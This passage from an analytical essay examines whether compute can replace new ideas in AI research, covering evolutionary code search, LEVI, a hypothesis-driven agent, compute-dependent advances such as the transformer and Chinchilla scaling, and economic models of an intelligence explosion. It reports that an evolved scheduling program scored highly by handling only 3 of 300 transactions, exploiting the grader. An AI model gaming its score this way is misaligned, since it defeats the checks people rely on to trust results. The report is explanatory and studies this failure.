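| Heilbronn triangle problem (mathematics) | 6.0 | 1.31 to 1.33 | 1.23 to 1.28 |
| Sending data between clouds | 5.8 | 1.02 to 1.06 | 0.99 to 1.05 |
| Circle packing (mathematics) | 4.6 | 1.02 to 1.04 | 1.01 to 1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 7.2 | 1.03 to 1.04 | 1.02 to 1.04 |
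| Placing models on servers | 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When evolution and sampling used the same number of tokens, evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 pairs of method and task, including one where sampling was slightly ahead. Its three larger advantages were all on the Heilbronn problem, which asks where to place points in a triangle so that no three form a very small triangle. Oved and colleagues think that a good solution to this problem can be improved step by step for a long time, while on the other tasks starting afresh works almost as well.

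The results probably understate evolution's advantage over independent sampling, because the comparison ended when the pool of independent answers ran out, about a fifth of the way through the logged evolutionary runs. By then sampling had almost stopped improving, while evolution was still improving. On the two mathematical tasks, results with a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had the same division between tasks, and results with a third model showed that the size of the advantage also depends on the model. All five tasks can be scored quickly and automatically, so the results provide little evidence about searches in which each test is a training run.

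Oved and colleagues obtained the transaction-scheduling scores above after removing a cheat. The highest-scoring program had seemed five times as good as the baseline, but it scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions, and the scoring code accepted it. A companion study, *Evolution or Illusion* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), reports that two of the forty runs of one method found this trick. A single run would probably have missed it. More compute therefore makes a search more likely to find a flaw in the score, and anyone planning a search millions of times larger has to expect this.

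The companion study also found that the ranking of methods depends on the number of runs. On the cloud task, the method that ranked last of three with one run ranked first when the researchers kept the best of forty runs. A published comparison based on one or two runs is therefore weak evidence that one search procedure is better than another.

### Whether a better search can replace a larger model

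*LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) claims that a better search procedure can make up for a weaker language model. The method begins by asking for programs that differ as much as possible, and at first it keeps even the poor ones. It then sorts all programs into cells by features of their code or behaviour and keeps only the best in each cell, so the population stays varied. A small model makes about 90% of the edits. A larger one occasionally looks at the best programs from several cells and proposes something unlike any of them.

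LEVI beat the best published result on six of seven computer-systems tasks. It spent $4.50 on most of the seven, while earlier methods spent $15 to $30 using more expensive models. To separate the effect of the search from that of the model, Tanveer also ran LEVI and three other systems with the same small model and 750 evaluations each. On transaction scheduling, LEVI scored 67.6 and the next best reported score was 59.9. This is a fair comparison of search procedures, though it rests on three runs per system. The suite's scheduling test accepted incomplete schedules, so a win on that task needs an independent check.

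The initial set of varied programs contributed the most to LEVI's performance. Without it, LEVI's score on transaction scheduling fell from 68.3 to 62.8, and on another scheduling task the search hardly improved on its starting point. Asking for many different programs is close to sampling, so this result fits the finding that sampling does well on these tasks.

The larger model was unnecessary for transaction scheduling, where the search without it did slightly better. But on a task that spreads the work of a large model over many GPUs, the small model got stuck at 57.2 with programs that all had the same structure, while full LEVI, which includes the larger model, reached 63.9. Finding a different kind of solution still took a model with more knowledge. This matters for missing ingredients, which are by definition unlike what the search already has.

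LEVI's savings also came from an idea replacing compute, rather than the reverse. A person thought of a better way to organise the search, which reduced the compute and model size required. Tanveer adds that LEVI saves money partly by testing more programs, which works poorly when each test takes hours, as it does when the candidates are methods for training a model.

### The hypothesis-driven agent

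Smith built an agent that imitates the scientific method instead of evolution. For every change, it writes a hypothesis and a numerical prediction, changes the code, runs the test and explains any difference from the prediction. When it gets stuck, a second agent proposes a new way of looking at the problem. The agent wrote DALE, a program that finds short recurring patterns in DNA to which proteins bind. DALE scored 0.842 on 132 datasets, against 0.803 for STREME, the default tool in a standard software collection, and ran 11 times as fast.

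Smith points out that the search took about 2,100 calls to a language model, while FunSearch generated 2,000,000 programs for one result. These counts don't show that the agent was nearly 1,000 times as efficient, because the two systems worked on different problems and one call is not equivalent to one program. Smith's calls averaged 106,000 tokens, for a total of 229 million. Spread over FunSearch's programs, that total would be about 115 tokens each, which is less than a short program and its prompt usually take. FunSearch probably used more tokens, but far fewer than 1,000 times as many. The difference in cost was also small, since Smith estimates his own at a few hundred dollars.

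Smith then tested whether the scientific method had helped, and the results went against his original idea. He ran ten versions of the agent, most of them with some part of the procedure removed, and gave each version ten runs of 15 attempts. He also drew independent one-shot programs from the same model and calculated the expected best score out of 15. Seven of the ten versions failed to beat that score. The full procedure scored 0.794, against about 0.846 for the independent draws, and used seven to eight times as many tokens as they did.

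The version with the least structure scored best, at 0.890. Its prompt contained only the problem, the scoring interface, a baseline and the last attempt. But its lead disappeared on 53 datasets of real DNA that Smith had kept out of the search, where the best program from any of the agents scored 0.877 and the best independent draw scored 0.876. In one run, the score on the real datasets rose from 0.816 to 0.844, then fell to 0.699 while the agent's score on the small test was still improving.

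Smith concludes that such agents only sample, select and recombine what the model learned in training. His experiments support this for one mid-sized model, GLM-4.7, on one problem that people had worked on for thirty years. They are weak evidence about stronger models, or about problems where the training data contains no good answer. They do show that an agent can carry out all the steps of research without those steps being what produces its result.

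### Tuning, recombination, rediscovery and new mechanisms

These results differ in how far they went beyond what people had supplied. Tuning finds better settings or a better arrangement for something that already exists. Recombination puts known parts together in a new way. Rediscovery finds an idea that people already had but did not give to the search. A new mechanism does its job in a way nobody had described.

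| Find | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's faster operation for Gemini and its job scheduling | Tuning | Better ways to divide known work |
| AmoebaNet and other cells | Recombination | Known layers connected in new ways |
| Primer | Recombination | Two small edits to the Transformer |
| Lion | Recombination | Sign updates and momentum, with new averaging rates |
| Designs from ASI-Arch and Genesys | Recombination | Mostly known components |
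| DALE | Recombination | Standard pattern-finding steps with new selection rules |
| AutoML-Zero's programs | Rediscovery | Known training methods built from basic operations |
| NeuroGate | Between recombination and new mechanism | Known parts with a new control signal |
| AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication | New mechanism, in mathematics | A procedure with fewer multiplications than any known before |
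| DiscoRL | New mechanism | Predictions whose meaning the search chose |

Some of these placements are debatable. Any new mechanism looks like a recombination if one breaks it into small enough parts, and a critic could describe the Transformer as a recombination of attention and older layers. The table also depends on what people already knew. If nobody had published the standard training method, AutoML-Zero's rediscovery of it would count as a very important new mechanism. This is the best evidence in the record that a search can find a major idea, though its designers already knew the idea.

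None of these discoveries is a missing ingredient, meaning an idea that lets systems do something known methods can't do with any feasible amount of compute. Lion, Primer and AlphaEvolve's faster operation only reduce the compute needed for training that was possible before, and forecasts already include such savings as algorithmic progress.

DiscoRL comes closest, because it is a general learning rule and parts of it were new. But it learns games that existing rules also learn, and DQN still beats it in some settings. Luo notes that developers who use reinforcement learning on language models rely on PPO and GRPO, which people designed. The case would be much stronger if Disco103 or a successor let agents learn from far fewer attempts, or over much longer tasks, and developers replaced PPO and GRPO with it.

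### Small searches and weak proposers

Someone who expects compute to substitute for ideas can reply that we can't conclude much from this record because the searches were small, and this is partly right. Disco103 took at most 3 × 10²² FLOP. A search using 10³⁰ FLOP would be about 30 million times as large, and biological evolution, on Cotra's estimate, used more than 10¹⁸ times as much compute as Disco103. A search that needs millions of times more compute to succeed would have looked like a failure at every size anyone has tried. DiscoRL also improved as its developers added environments and experience, and on the Heilbronn problem evolutionary search kept gaining after sampling had levelled off.

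How much more compute would help depends on the kind of search. With 30 million times as many tries, a blind search could pin down only about 25 more bits of a design, or roughly two lines of an optimiser in the notation that Chen and colleagues used. A search like DiscoRL's could gain far more, because each round indicates how to improve the rule. But it needs a form of rule that it can adjust smoothly and environments that reward the missing ability, and more compute doesn't provide either. The cheats on transaction scheduling and the falling scores in Smith's long run also show that a larger search can use its extra compute to exploit flaws in its score.

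The other part of the reply is that the proposers were weak. The early searches relied on random edits, and the 2026 controls mostly used cheap or mid-sized models such as GPT-5-mini, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3-30B, which are far less capable than the strongest models of 2026. LEVI's result on spreading work over GPUs supports this, since the larger model reached solutions that the small one never found.

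A better proposer would probably find better designs, and perhaps a real missing ingredient. But the gain would come from the model's better ideas, and the search around it might add little, as it did on most of the tasks that Oved and colleagues tested. The relevant compute would then be what is used to train and run the model, and progress would depend on how good AI systems become at research. A forecaster who relies on this reply can't also use the evolution anchor to estimate the compute needed for the discovery, because 10⁴¹ FLOP is an estimate for a search whose proposer has no prior knowledge.

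## Which past advances needed large experiments to be found

People came up with nearly all the ideas behind current language models, and automated searches have mostly tuned and recombined them. Compute still mattered because people needed it to test each idea. Some ideas proved useful in tests on a single machine, so a shortage of compute probably didn't delay their discovery for long. Others looked useless until somebody spent millions of dollars on a trial, so researchers without that money could have the right idea and reject it.

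### How much compute goes to experiments

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI based these figures on press reports of OpenAI's total compute spending and its own estimates of what each released model cost to train. It did not count trial runs that prepare for a final run as final training.

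The other 90% includes synthetic data (text that models write for other models to learn from), so it is an upper limit on experiment compute. The estimate covers one company in one year, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports the same pattern at other developers. Even without salaries, OpenAI's research compute cost ten times as much as its final runs, which is at the top of the range Cotra expected for large projects.

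These budgets show that developers value experiments highly, but not that the discoveries required them, since a rich company may run tests it could have done without. Epoch AI notes that a competitor who learned which methods work could repeat the results for a fraction of the cost. Most of the money therefore buys knowledge of which methods work, and the historical record gives some idea of how much compute that knowledge required.

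### Advances that help only at scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* divides past advances into two classes by comparing each new method with the one it replaced, at low and high compute. Compute-independent advances help about equally at both levels, while compute-dependent advances do little or even hurt at low compute but help a great deal at high compute. The paper measures the effect as the compute-equivalent gain, the factor f from the earlier example, which is how many times as much compute the old method needs to get the same result.

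The estimate for the transformer comes from the translation results in the original 2017 paper. The best earlier English-to-French model took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and a transformer that did at least as well took 3.3 × 10¹⁸, or 23 times less. A similar comparison for a larger transformer gives a factor of about 50.

The University of Chicago researchers then ran their own tests on small versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They added one method at a time and counted how many training steps the model needed to match the unmodified one.

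| Advance | What it does | Class | Gain in published results | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Processes all the words of a text at once | Dependent | 20 to 50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Uses only part of the network for each word | Dependent | 7 to 11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention | Relates each word to only some earlier words | Dependent | 4.8 to 7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
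| Multi-query attention | Stores less data for each word | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | Keeps signals in the network within a steady range | Independent | 1.7 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | Encodes how far apart words are | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Reorders a calculation to suit the chip's memory | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
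| The three independent advances together | | Independent | | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Some methods have a gain of 1 because they save something other than training FLOP. FlashAttention cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes, and multi-query attention made text generation about 12 times as fast in its original tests.

The results fit the two classes but are weak evidence for them. The researchers did not test the two advances with the largest gains, and their larger model was only about twice the size of the smaller one. Neither compute-dependent method had a gain above 1, so the tests show that these methods stop hurting performance as the model grows, but not that they start to improve it. The gains from the compute-independent methods also shrank in the larger model, though by definition they should have stayed about the same.

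The published numbers for the larger model also conflict. Both compute-dependent methods ended with slightly lower error than the unmodified model, so their gains should be at least 1. If the error figures are right, sparse attention hurt the small model and helped the larger one, which supports the classification better than the gains in the table do.

### Two changes that account for most of the measured progress

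Earlier research estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where that gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues tested the well-known improvements on small models. Those improvements accounted for less than a factor of 10, and published estimates for other improvements added less than another factor of 10. The researchers suspected that the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with compute.

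To test this, they trained transformers and LSTMs of increasing size, up to 29 million parameters, and tuned the learning rate separately for each type. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. For both types, the avoidable part of the error fell smoothly as compute C increased:

avoidable error = A × C⁻ᵃ

The exponent a was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. When a transformer's compute rises tenfold, an LSTM's compute must rise about 24-fold (10^(0.093/0.067)) to match the gain. The transformer's compute advantage therefore grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in its compute. An early-style transformer without four later improvements had an exponent of 0.089, so those improvements hardly changed how well the model scaled.

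Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget. At that scale they can account for a total gain of 3,360-fold (3.5 OOMs). The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352 (2.5 OOMs), and a change called Chinchilla scaling contributes a factor of 3.7 (0.6 OOMs). Together they make up 88% of the gain in OOMs.

Chinchilla scaling is a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase in compute on a larger model. Under their formulas, a developer with 1,000 times the compute would train a model 155 times as large on 6.5 times as much text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained a model named Chinchilla, found that both should grow about equally, by roughly 30 times each for the same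 increase in compute.

Gundlach and colleagues' formula for the savings gives a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.4 at 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴. Someone experimenting at 10²⁰ FLOP would have had little reason to doubt the older rule. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models in Kaplan's experiments. This is the clearest case of an advance that needed large experiments, because the small ones had supported the wrong rule. The calculation assumes that developers followed each rule while it was current, but for many models nobody knows whether they did.

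The total of 3,360 is very uncertain. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be 485 or 35,860, even with the curves fixed to the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Few researchers have tried to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticised an earlier version of the study for extrapolating across five orders of magnitude, and the revised version still does so across about as many. The finding that the two changes account for most of the gain is more stable, since it still holds when the exponents vary by 25%.

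Epoch AI also thinks that better training data explains much of the progress. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026, tested this by combining each year's leading public model design from 2019 to 2025 with each year's leading public text collection, and scoring the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data produced a gain of 12.0 and better model designs a gain of 3.7.

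That result doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues, because the test excludes both of the changes they found to be large. Its earliest design, GPT-2, was already a transformer, and the test used the best balance of model size and text for every combination. It therefore measures only the smaller improvements, which Gundlach and colleagues also found to be modest. The researchers who ran the test argue that work on model design mattered mainly because it let developers use much more compute without training becoming unstable or running out of memory.

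Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) suggests that compute-dependent advances may be even more important than Gundlach and colleagues found. Gundlach's team assigned mixture of experts a constant gain of 2. Two other studies found that its gain increases with compute, though their estimates differ, with one estimating a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other a gain of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP.

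### How researchers found the transformer

Both studies treat the transformer as compute-dependent, but its discovery took little compute. An advantage that grows with scale may already be visible in small models. At the highest error level that Gundlach and colleagues compared, a transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. But *Rethinking LLM Advancement* cites a study of speech-sound models in which LSTMs were more efficient at small scale.

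*Attention Is All You Need*, published in June 2017 by eight researchers working at Google, described the transformer. Its contribution note credits Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing to replace recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, with self-attention, in which every word in a text draws directly on the others. Attention had already been added to recurrent networks. Dropping the recurrent part let a chip process all the words at once instead of one after another.

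The paper's experiments took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, according to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). The researchers ran them on a single machine with eight GPUs, which at full speed could have done the work in about five and a half days. A computer that performs a billion operations per second, roughly a desktop machine of 2000, would have needed almost 1,300 years. Testing the idea therefore required the hardware of the 2010s, but by 2017 many groups could have done it.

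The team designed the transformer and tried many variants by hand, without automated search. Google was also running an automated search, by Zoph and Le, at about the same time, which may have used up to 250 times as much compute as the transformer experiments. Its candidates for the image task were classifiers built from layers of filters, so it could not have produced a transformer with any amount of compute.

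Researchers with ten times the compute in 2016 but no new ideas would probably not have found the transformer. Large runs came later and showed how far its advantage would grow.

### How researchers found training on written-out reasoning

Current reasoning models write out their working before they answer. To train them, developers give a model problems whose answers a program can check, have it try each one many times, and adjust its parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. OpenAI announced o1, the first prominent model of this kind, in 2024, and DeepSeek published a training method with its R1 model in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models gained about as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute.

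The method has no single inventor and combines older ideas, including reinforcement learning, which goes back decades. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that language models solve more problems when a prompt leads them to write out intermediate steps. They found the benefit only in very large models, with around 100 billion parameters, and smaller models often did worse when they wrote out the steps. Other researchers soon began training models on the models' own successful reasoning.

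Scale probably matters because the training can only reinforce successes. Suppose a model attempts each problem 16 times. If one attempt in ten succeeds, there is an 81% chance of at least one success. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, the chance is 0.16%, and the model learns almost nothing. Making 10,000 attempts per problem would raise the chance to 63%, but would take 625 times as much compute. Training a better model first usually takes less.

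Forethought reports several studies in which reasoning training levelled off much earlier in small models than in large ones. It calls the evidence only suggestive, because nobody has measured the gain across a range of compute as Gundlach and colleagues did for the transformer. That would be difficult because reasoning training follows many other training stages that also affect the result, and its main value may be on problems unlike those in training, for which no standard test exists.

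Epoch AI concludes that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model the size of GPT-2, even though someone could have had the idea by then. Unlike with the transformer, researchers had most of the idea before they had a model large enough to show that it worked.

Published accounts don't attribute any part of the method to a design search. People chose the problems, the scoring and the rules for updating the model. The model does learn ways of reasoning during training that nobody wrote down, but only after people have set up the training to reward them.

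### Ideas first shown on small budgets

Many researchers doubt that discovery needs much compute, and Barnett's study is the best evidence for this view. It covers 36 innovations used to train two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett estimated the total FLOP of the experiments in the original paper and the speed of the hardware they ran on. About half of the innovations could have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about half could have been developed on eight NVIDIA H100 chips.

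The half that took the least compute includes some of the most important ideas. The experiments behind byte-pair encoding, the standard way of splitting text into tokens, took 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and those behind the optimiser AdamW took 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The experiments behind Chinchilla scaling took 10²³ FLOP, about 2,600 times as much as those behind the transformer. Those behind DeepSeek's version of mixture of experts took slightly more than the Chinchilla experiments.

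A quarter of the 36 innovations used almost no total computation (FLOP), mostly because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and can be checked without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. One method for spreading a model over many chips needed a cluster as fast as about 480 H100s, though only for short tests. A researcher limited to a small budget and eight chips would therefore have missed more than half of the innovations.

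Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, preliminary trials and the earlier research that each idea built on. They also omit most of the later work that confirmed the ideas in large models. A team that tried 20 ideas to find a good one would have used far more compute than its paper reports. Barnett therefore calls the figures a lower limit on the compute that researchers used. The discoveries may have required less compute than the figures show, because a team with less would have been more careful with it.

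Budgets for experiments have also been growing. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the total used to develop each one rose by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while computing speed per dollar rose by a factor of only about 1.3. If the trend continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP to develop, which is still 10 to 100 times less than developers used to train leading models in 2025. Budgets may be growing because researchers have already found most of the ideas visible at small scale, or simply because companies with large budgets use what they have. Barnett's data don't show which explanation is right.

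A method that helps most at large scale can still take little compute to discover, as the transformer did. Chinchilla scaling took a lot of compute to demonstrate because its benefit is tiny in small runs. The compute needed for discovery depends on how large a run must be before the new method clearly beats a well-tuned version of the old one.

### Why an old idea can go unused for years

Mixture of experts dates from 1991. The network contains many specialised parts, and a small router picks a few of them for each input, so the model can have far more parameters without much more computation. Small models gain little from this, because routing adds computation and each part is too small to specialise. The method became standard in large language models only after engineers worked out how to spread the parts over many chips.

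Researchers introduced multi-query attention in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was rarely a problem. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) explains that its benefits became obvious only as models grew. Developers then adopted it for large models such as PaLM. The idea had been public for years, but anyone who tested it on small models would have correctly found little benefit.

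In the fixed-ideas test, an idea from an old paper that nobody could test properly counts as existing, so more compute could reveal its value without any new thinking. If the idea that advanced AI needs is already in such a paper, compute is the main obstacle.

Developers also use large experiments to weed out ideas that work only in small models. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said there are many such ideas, according to Epoch AI. In a 2025 interview quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, explained that the company's researchers narrow down ideas by hand in the same way that a design search does automatically. He hopes automated search will make this much faster, with people only steering it.

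Forethought adds that more compute makes good ideas easier to recognise. If nobody had discovered the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would have beaten an LSTM by perhaps a factor of 100 at current budgets, so researchers would need less judgment to notice it. This partly supports Kokotajlo's claim that discoveries take less insight at larger scale, though someone would still have to build the flawed transformer first.

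Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, doubts that discovery depends on the largest runs. Josephson reports Davidson's argument that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few organisations can now afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that "small" now means dozens or hundreds of H100s. A hundred H100s running at full speed for one day perform about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than 200 times the compute of all the experiments in the transformer paper. That is enough to reveal many compute-dependent advances, though probably not one that first appears at 10²⁴ FLOP. Josephson accepts that researchers' judgment about which results will hold at larger scale makes these mid-sized experiments more informative, so a shortage of compute hinders a skilled team less than an unskilled one.

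## How far research labour, human or AI, can replace experiment compute

If good judgment makes small experiments more informative, research labour can partly replace large ones. How much it can replace matters more now that AI systems do research, since a company could run far more AI researchers than it could hire people. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, and the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of people. By its account, fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, should speed up most, and fields with slow or expensive experiments least. AI research is part of computer science, but its experiments can be very expensive. If labour can't replace them, most of the new AI researchers would be waiting for compute to run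 experiments.

### A production function for research

Economists describe the problem with a production function, a formula for how much output a mix of inputs yields. A common choice has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here K is experiment compute, L is research labour and Y is research output, roughly the pace at which algorithms improve. The number a sets the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs uses about σ% more compute per researcher.

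Suppose a = 0.5 and both inputs start at 1, so Y also starts at 1. The table shows Y when compute stays at 1 and labour grows.

| Research labour | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

At σ = 0.5, output stays below 2 however many researchers the company adds. Output has a ceiling whenever σ is below 1, and with a = 0.5 that ceiling is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). It is 16 at σ = 0.8 and 512 at σ = 0.9, so a company with σ slightly below 1 could add a great deal of labour before the ceiling mattered.

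Researchers, human or AI, replace compute mainly by choosing experiments better. Suppose a laboratory can test ten of 1,000 proposals, one of which is worth finding. If it picks ten at random, it has a 1% chance of testing that one. If its researchers can reliably narrow the list to 100 proposals that include it, and the laboratory tests ten of those, the chance is 10%. Reaching 10% with random picks from the full list would take ten times the compute.

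Because a = 0.5 weights the inputs equally, the same table also applies when labour stays at 1 and compute grows. A forecaster who expects compute to replace researchers must assume a σ well above 1.

### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to measure σ for AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each observation includes the number of employees, their average pay, the company's research compute and the price of compute. If a company minimises its costs, the production function implies that

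ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r)

where w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. The slope of the line is σ. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period and the companies used far more of it per employee, which gave Whitfill and Wu an estimate of 2.58. At that value, compute and labour replace each other easily.

They then tried a different measure of compute. Leading models keep growing, so a fixed amount of compute pays for fewer experiments near the size of those models. In their alternative version, K becomes the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

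E = x × (research compute) / (compute for training its models)

The factor x allows for extrapolation from smaller runs, so if a run one thousandth of the full size is just as informative, x is 1,000. With E in place of K, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would be useless without extra experiments.

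The same data can support both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of a FLOP falls to a tenth, leading models take 100 times as much compute to train, and a company buys 100 times as much research compute for the same staff. If we count compute in FLOP, the company used 100 times as much per employee when the price fell tenfold, so σ is 2. If we count it in frontier experiments, each one costs ten times as much and the company runs as many per employee as before, so σ is 0.

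The weakest part of the data is the figure for research compute. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in the same year imply that experiments and other research took up to nine times as much compute as final training runs. If the ratio is wrong by the same factor every year, σ is unaffected because the constant term absorbs the error, but if the true ratio has been rising, both estimates are off.

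The other inputs are rough too. Headcounts include people who do no research, and for many years Whitfill and Wu had to estimate pay from job advertisements and salary websites. They repeated the analysis with different samples and methods.

| Sample or method | σ, using compute | σ, using frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 on | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
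| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Changes in pay predicted from local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in all cases. That is true of the right-hand column, where no estimate differs clearly from zero. In the left-hand column, 0.89 is below 1, though its margin of error includes 1. Four companies are too few to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions, but they consider the data for the compute version better. If that version were correct, however, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate, and it moved from 2.58 to −0.10.

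The choice depends partly on how many useful ideas are compute-dependent advances, which small tests miss. If most are, frontier experiments are the right unit. Even then, researchers can raise x by getting better at extrapolating from small runs, and raising x tenfold lets the same chips run ten times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, in effect assuming that AI researchers will extrapolate no better than people.

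They wanted σ in order to judge whether AI could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. In their model, the speed of improvement is proportional to A^φ × Y^λ, where A is the quality of the algorithms. A φ below 1 means that further proportional gains get harder to find as algorithms improve, and a λ below 1 means that researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another. Once AI can do a researcher's job, better algorithms allow more AI researchers to run on the same chips. For progress to explode,

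- φ + λ must exceed 1 if σ is above 1,
- φ + (1 − a)λ must exceed 1 if σ equals 1, and
- φ alone must exceed 1 if σ is below 1.

With φ = 0.4, λ = 0.8 and a = 0.5, these sums are 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, so progress explodes only if σ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find a φ above 1 fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

### Why σ can't date a single discovery

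Both estimates cover everything a company does to improve its algorithms, including cleaning data, speeding up code and tuning settings. A missing ingredient is a single discovery, and how far labour can replace compute in finding it may be quite different.

Suppose σ for the total is 2, and the ingredient is an idea nobody has had, with no visible benefit in runs below 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten times the compute won't bring the discovery forward if nobody thinks of the idea, and ten times the staff won't either if the company has only 10²² FLOP for each test and nobody works out a test that needs less compute. For this discovery σ is close to 0, even though the company can easily substitute between compute and labour in the rest of its work. Conversely, the transformer took so little compute to test that a general shortage of frontier experiments would hardly have delayed it.

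The formula is also unreliable at the extremes. With σ = 2.58 and a = 0.5, it implies that a company with one unit of compute and no researchers would improve its algorithms about a third as fast as a company with one unit of each. Nobody has observed a company without researchers. Whitfill and Wu's estimate comes from organisations with plenty of both inputs, and shows how they shifted the mix as prices changed. Someone who expects compute to find an ingredient without human ideas is therefore making a claim about a case the data don't cover.

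A third difficulty is that L is a single number. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, observes that models of this kind imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. More workers can make up for less skill in labelling data or checking results, but it is much less clear that they can make up for it in coming up with new ideas. The same doubt applies to a large supply of mediocre AI researchers.

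### When compute buys the labour

AI systems that do research run on chips, so a company can now use its compute for experiments or for labour. Some already use a lot of it for labour. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 a day of AI agents, which are systems that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor. One researcher in ten used more than $7,000 a day. These figures are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers. Over 250 working days, the median comes to more than $150,000, about as much as a salary.

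A low σ is a serious obstacle to a company whose experiment compute can't grow, but a much smaller one to a company that keeps buying chips. Suppose AI researchers are as good as human ones, and each unit of compute can provide either one unit of experiments or one unit of labour. A company with two units of compute splits them evenly and gets Y = 1. With 20 units, it can use ten for each and get Y = 10, whatever σ is. If it had to keep experiments at one unit and use the other 19 for AI researchers, it would get only Y = 1.9 at σ = 0.5.

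If AI systems could do everything researchers do, including coming up with new ideas, compute would then substitute for human insight under the fixed-ideas test at any value of σ. If they can do only part of the job, people remain a scarce third input that buying more chips doesn't increase. Two economic models from 2026 address how far such a partial replacement could go.

### Whether better AI speeds up research enough to sustain itself

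Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study a loop. Better algorithms make a more capable model from the same training compute. More capable models add to research effort, and more research effort finds better algorithms. Progress accelerates without additional chips or staff if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

(algorithmic progress per unit of research effort) × (research effort per unit of capability) × (capability per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

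They put the first number at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. A tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points, so the third number is about 6.5. The loop then sustains itself if each point on the index makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

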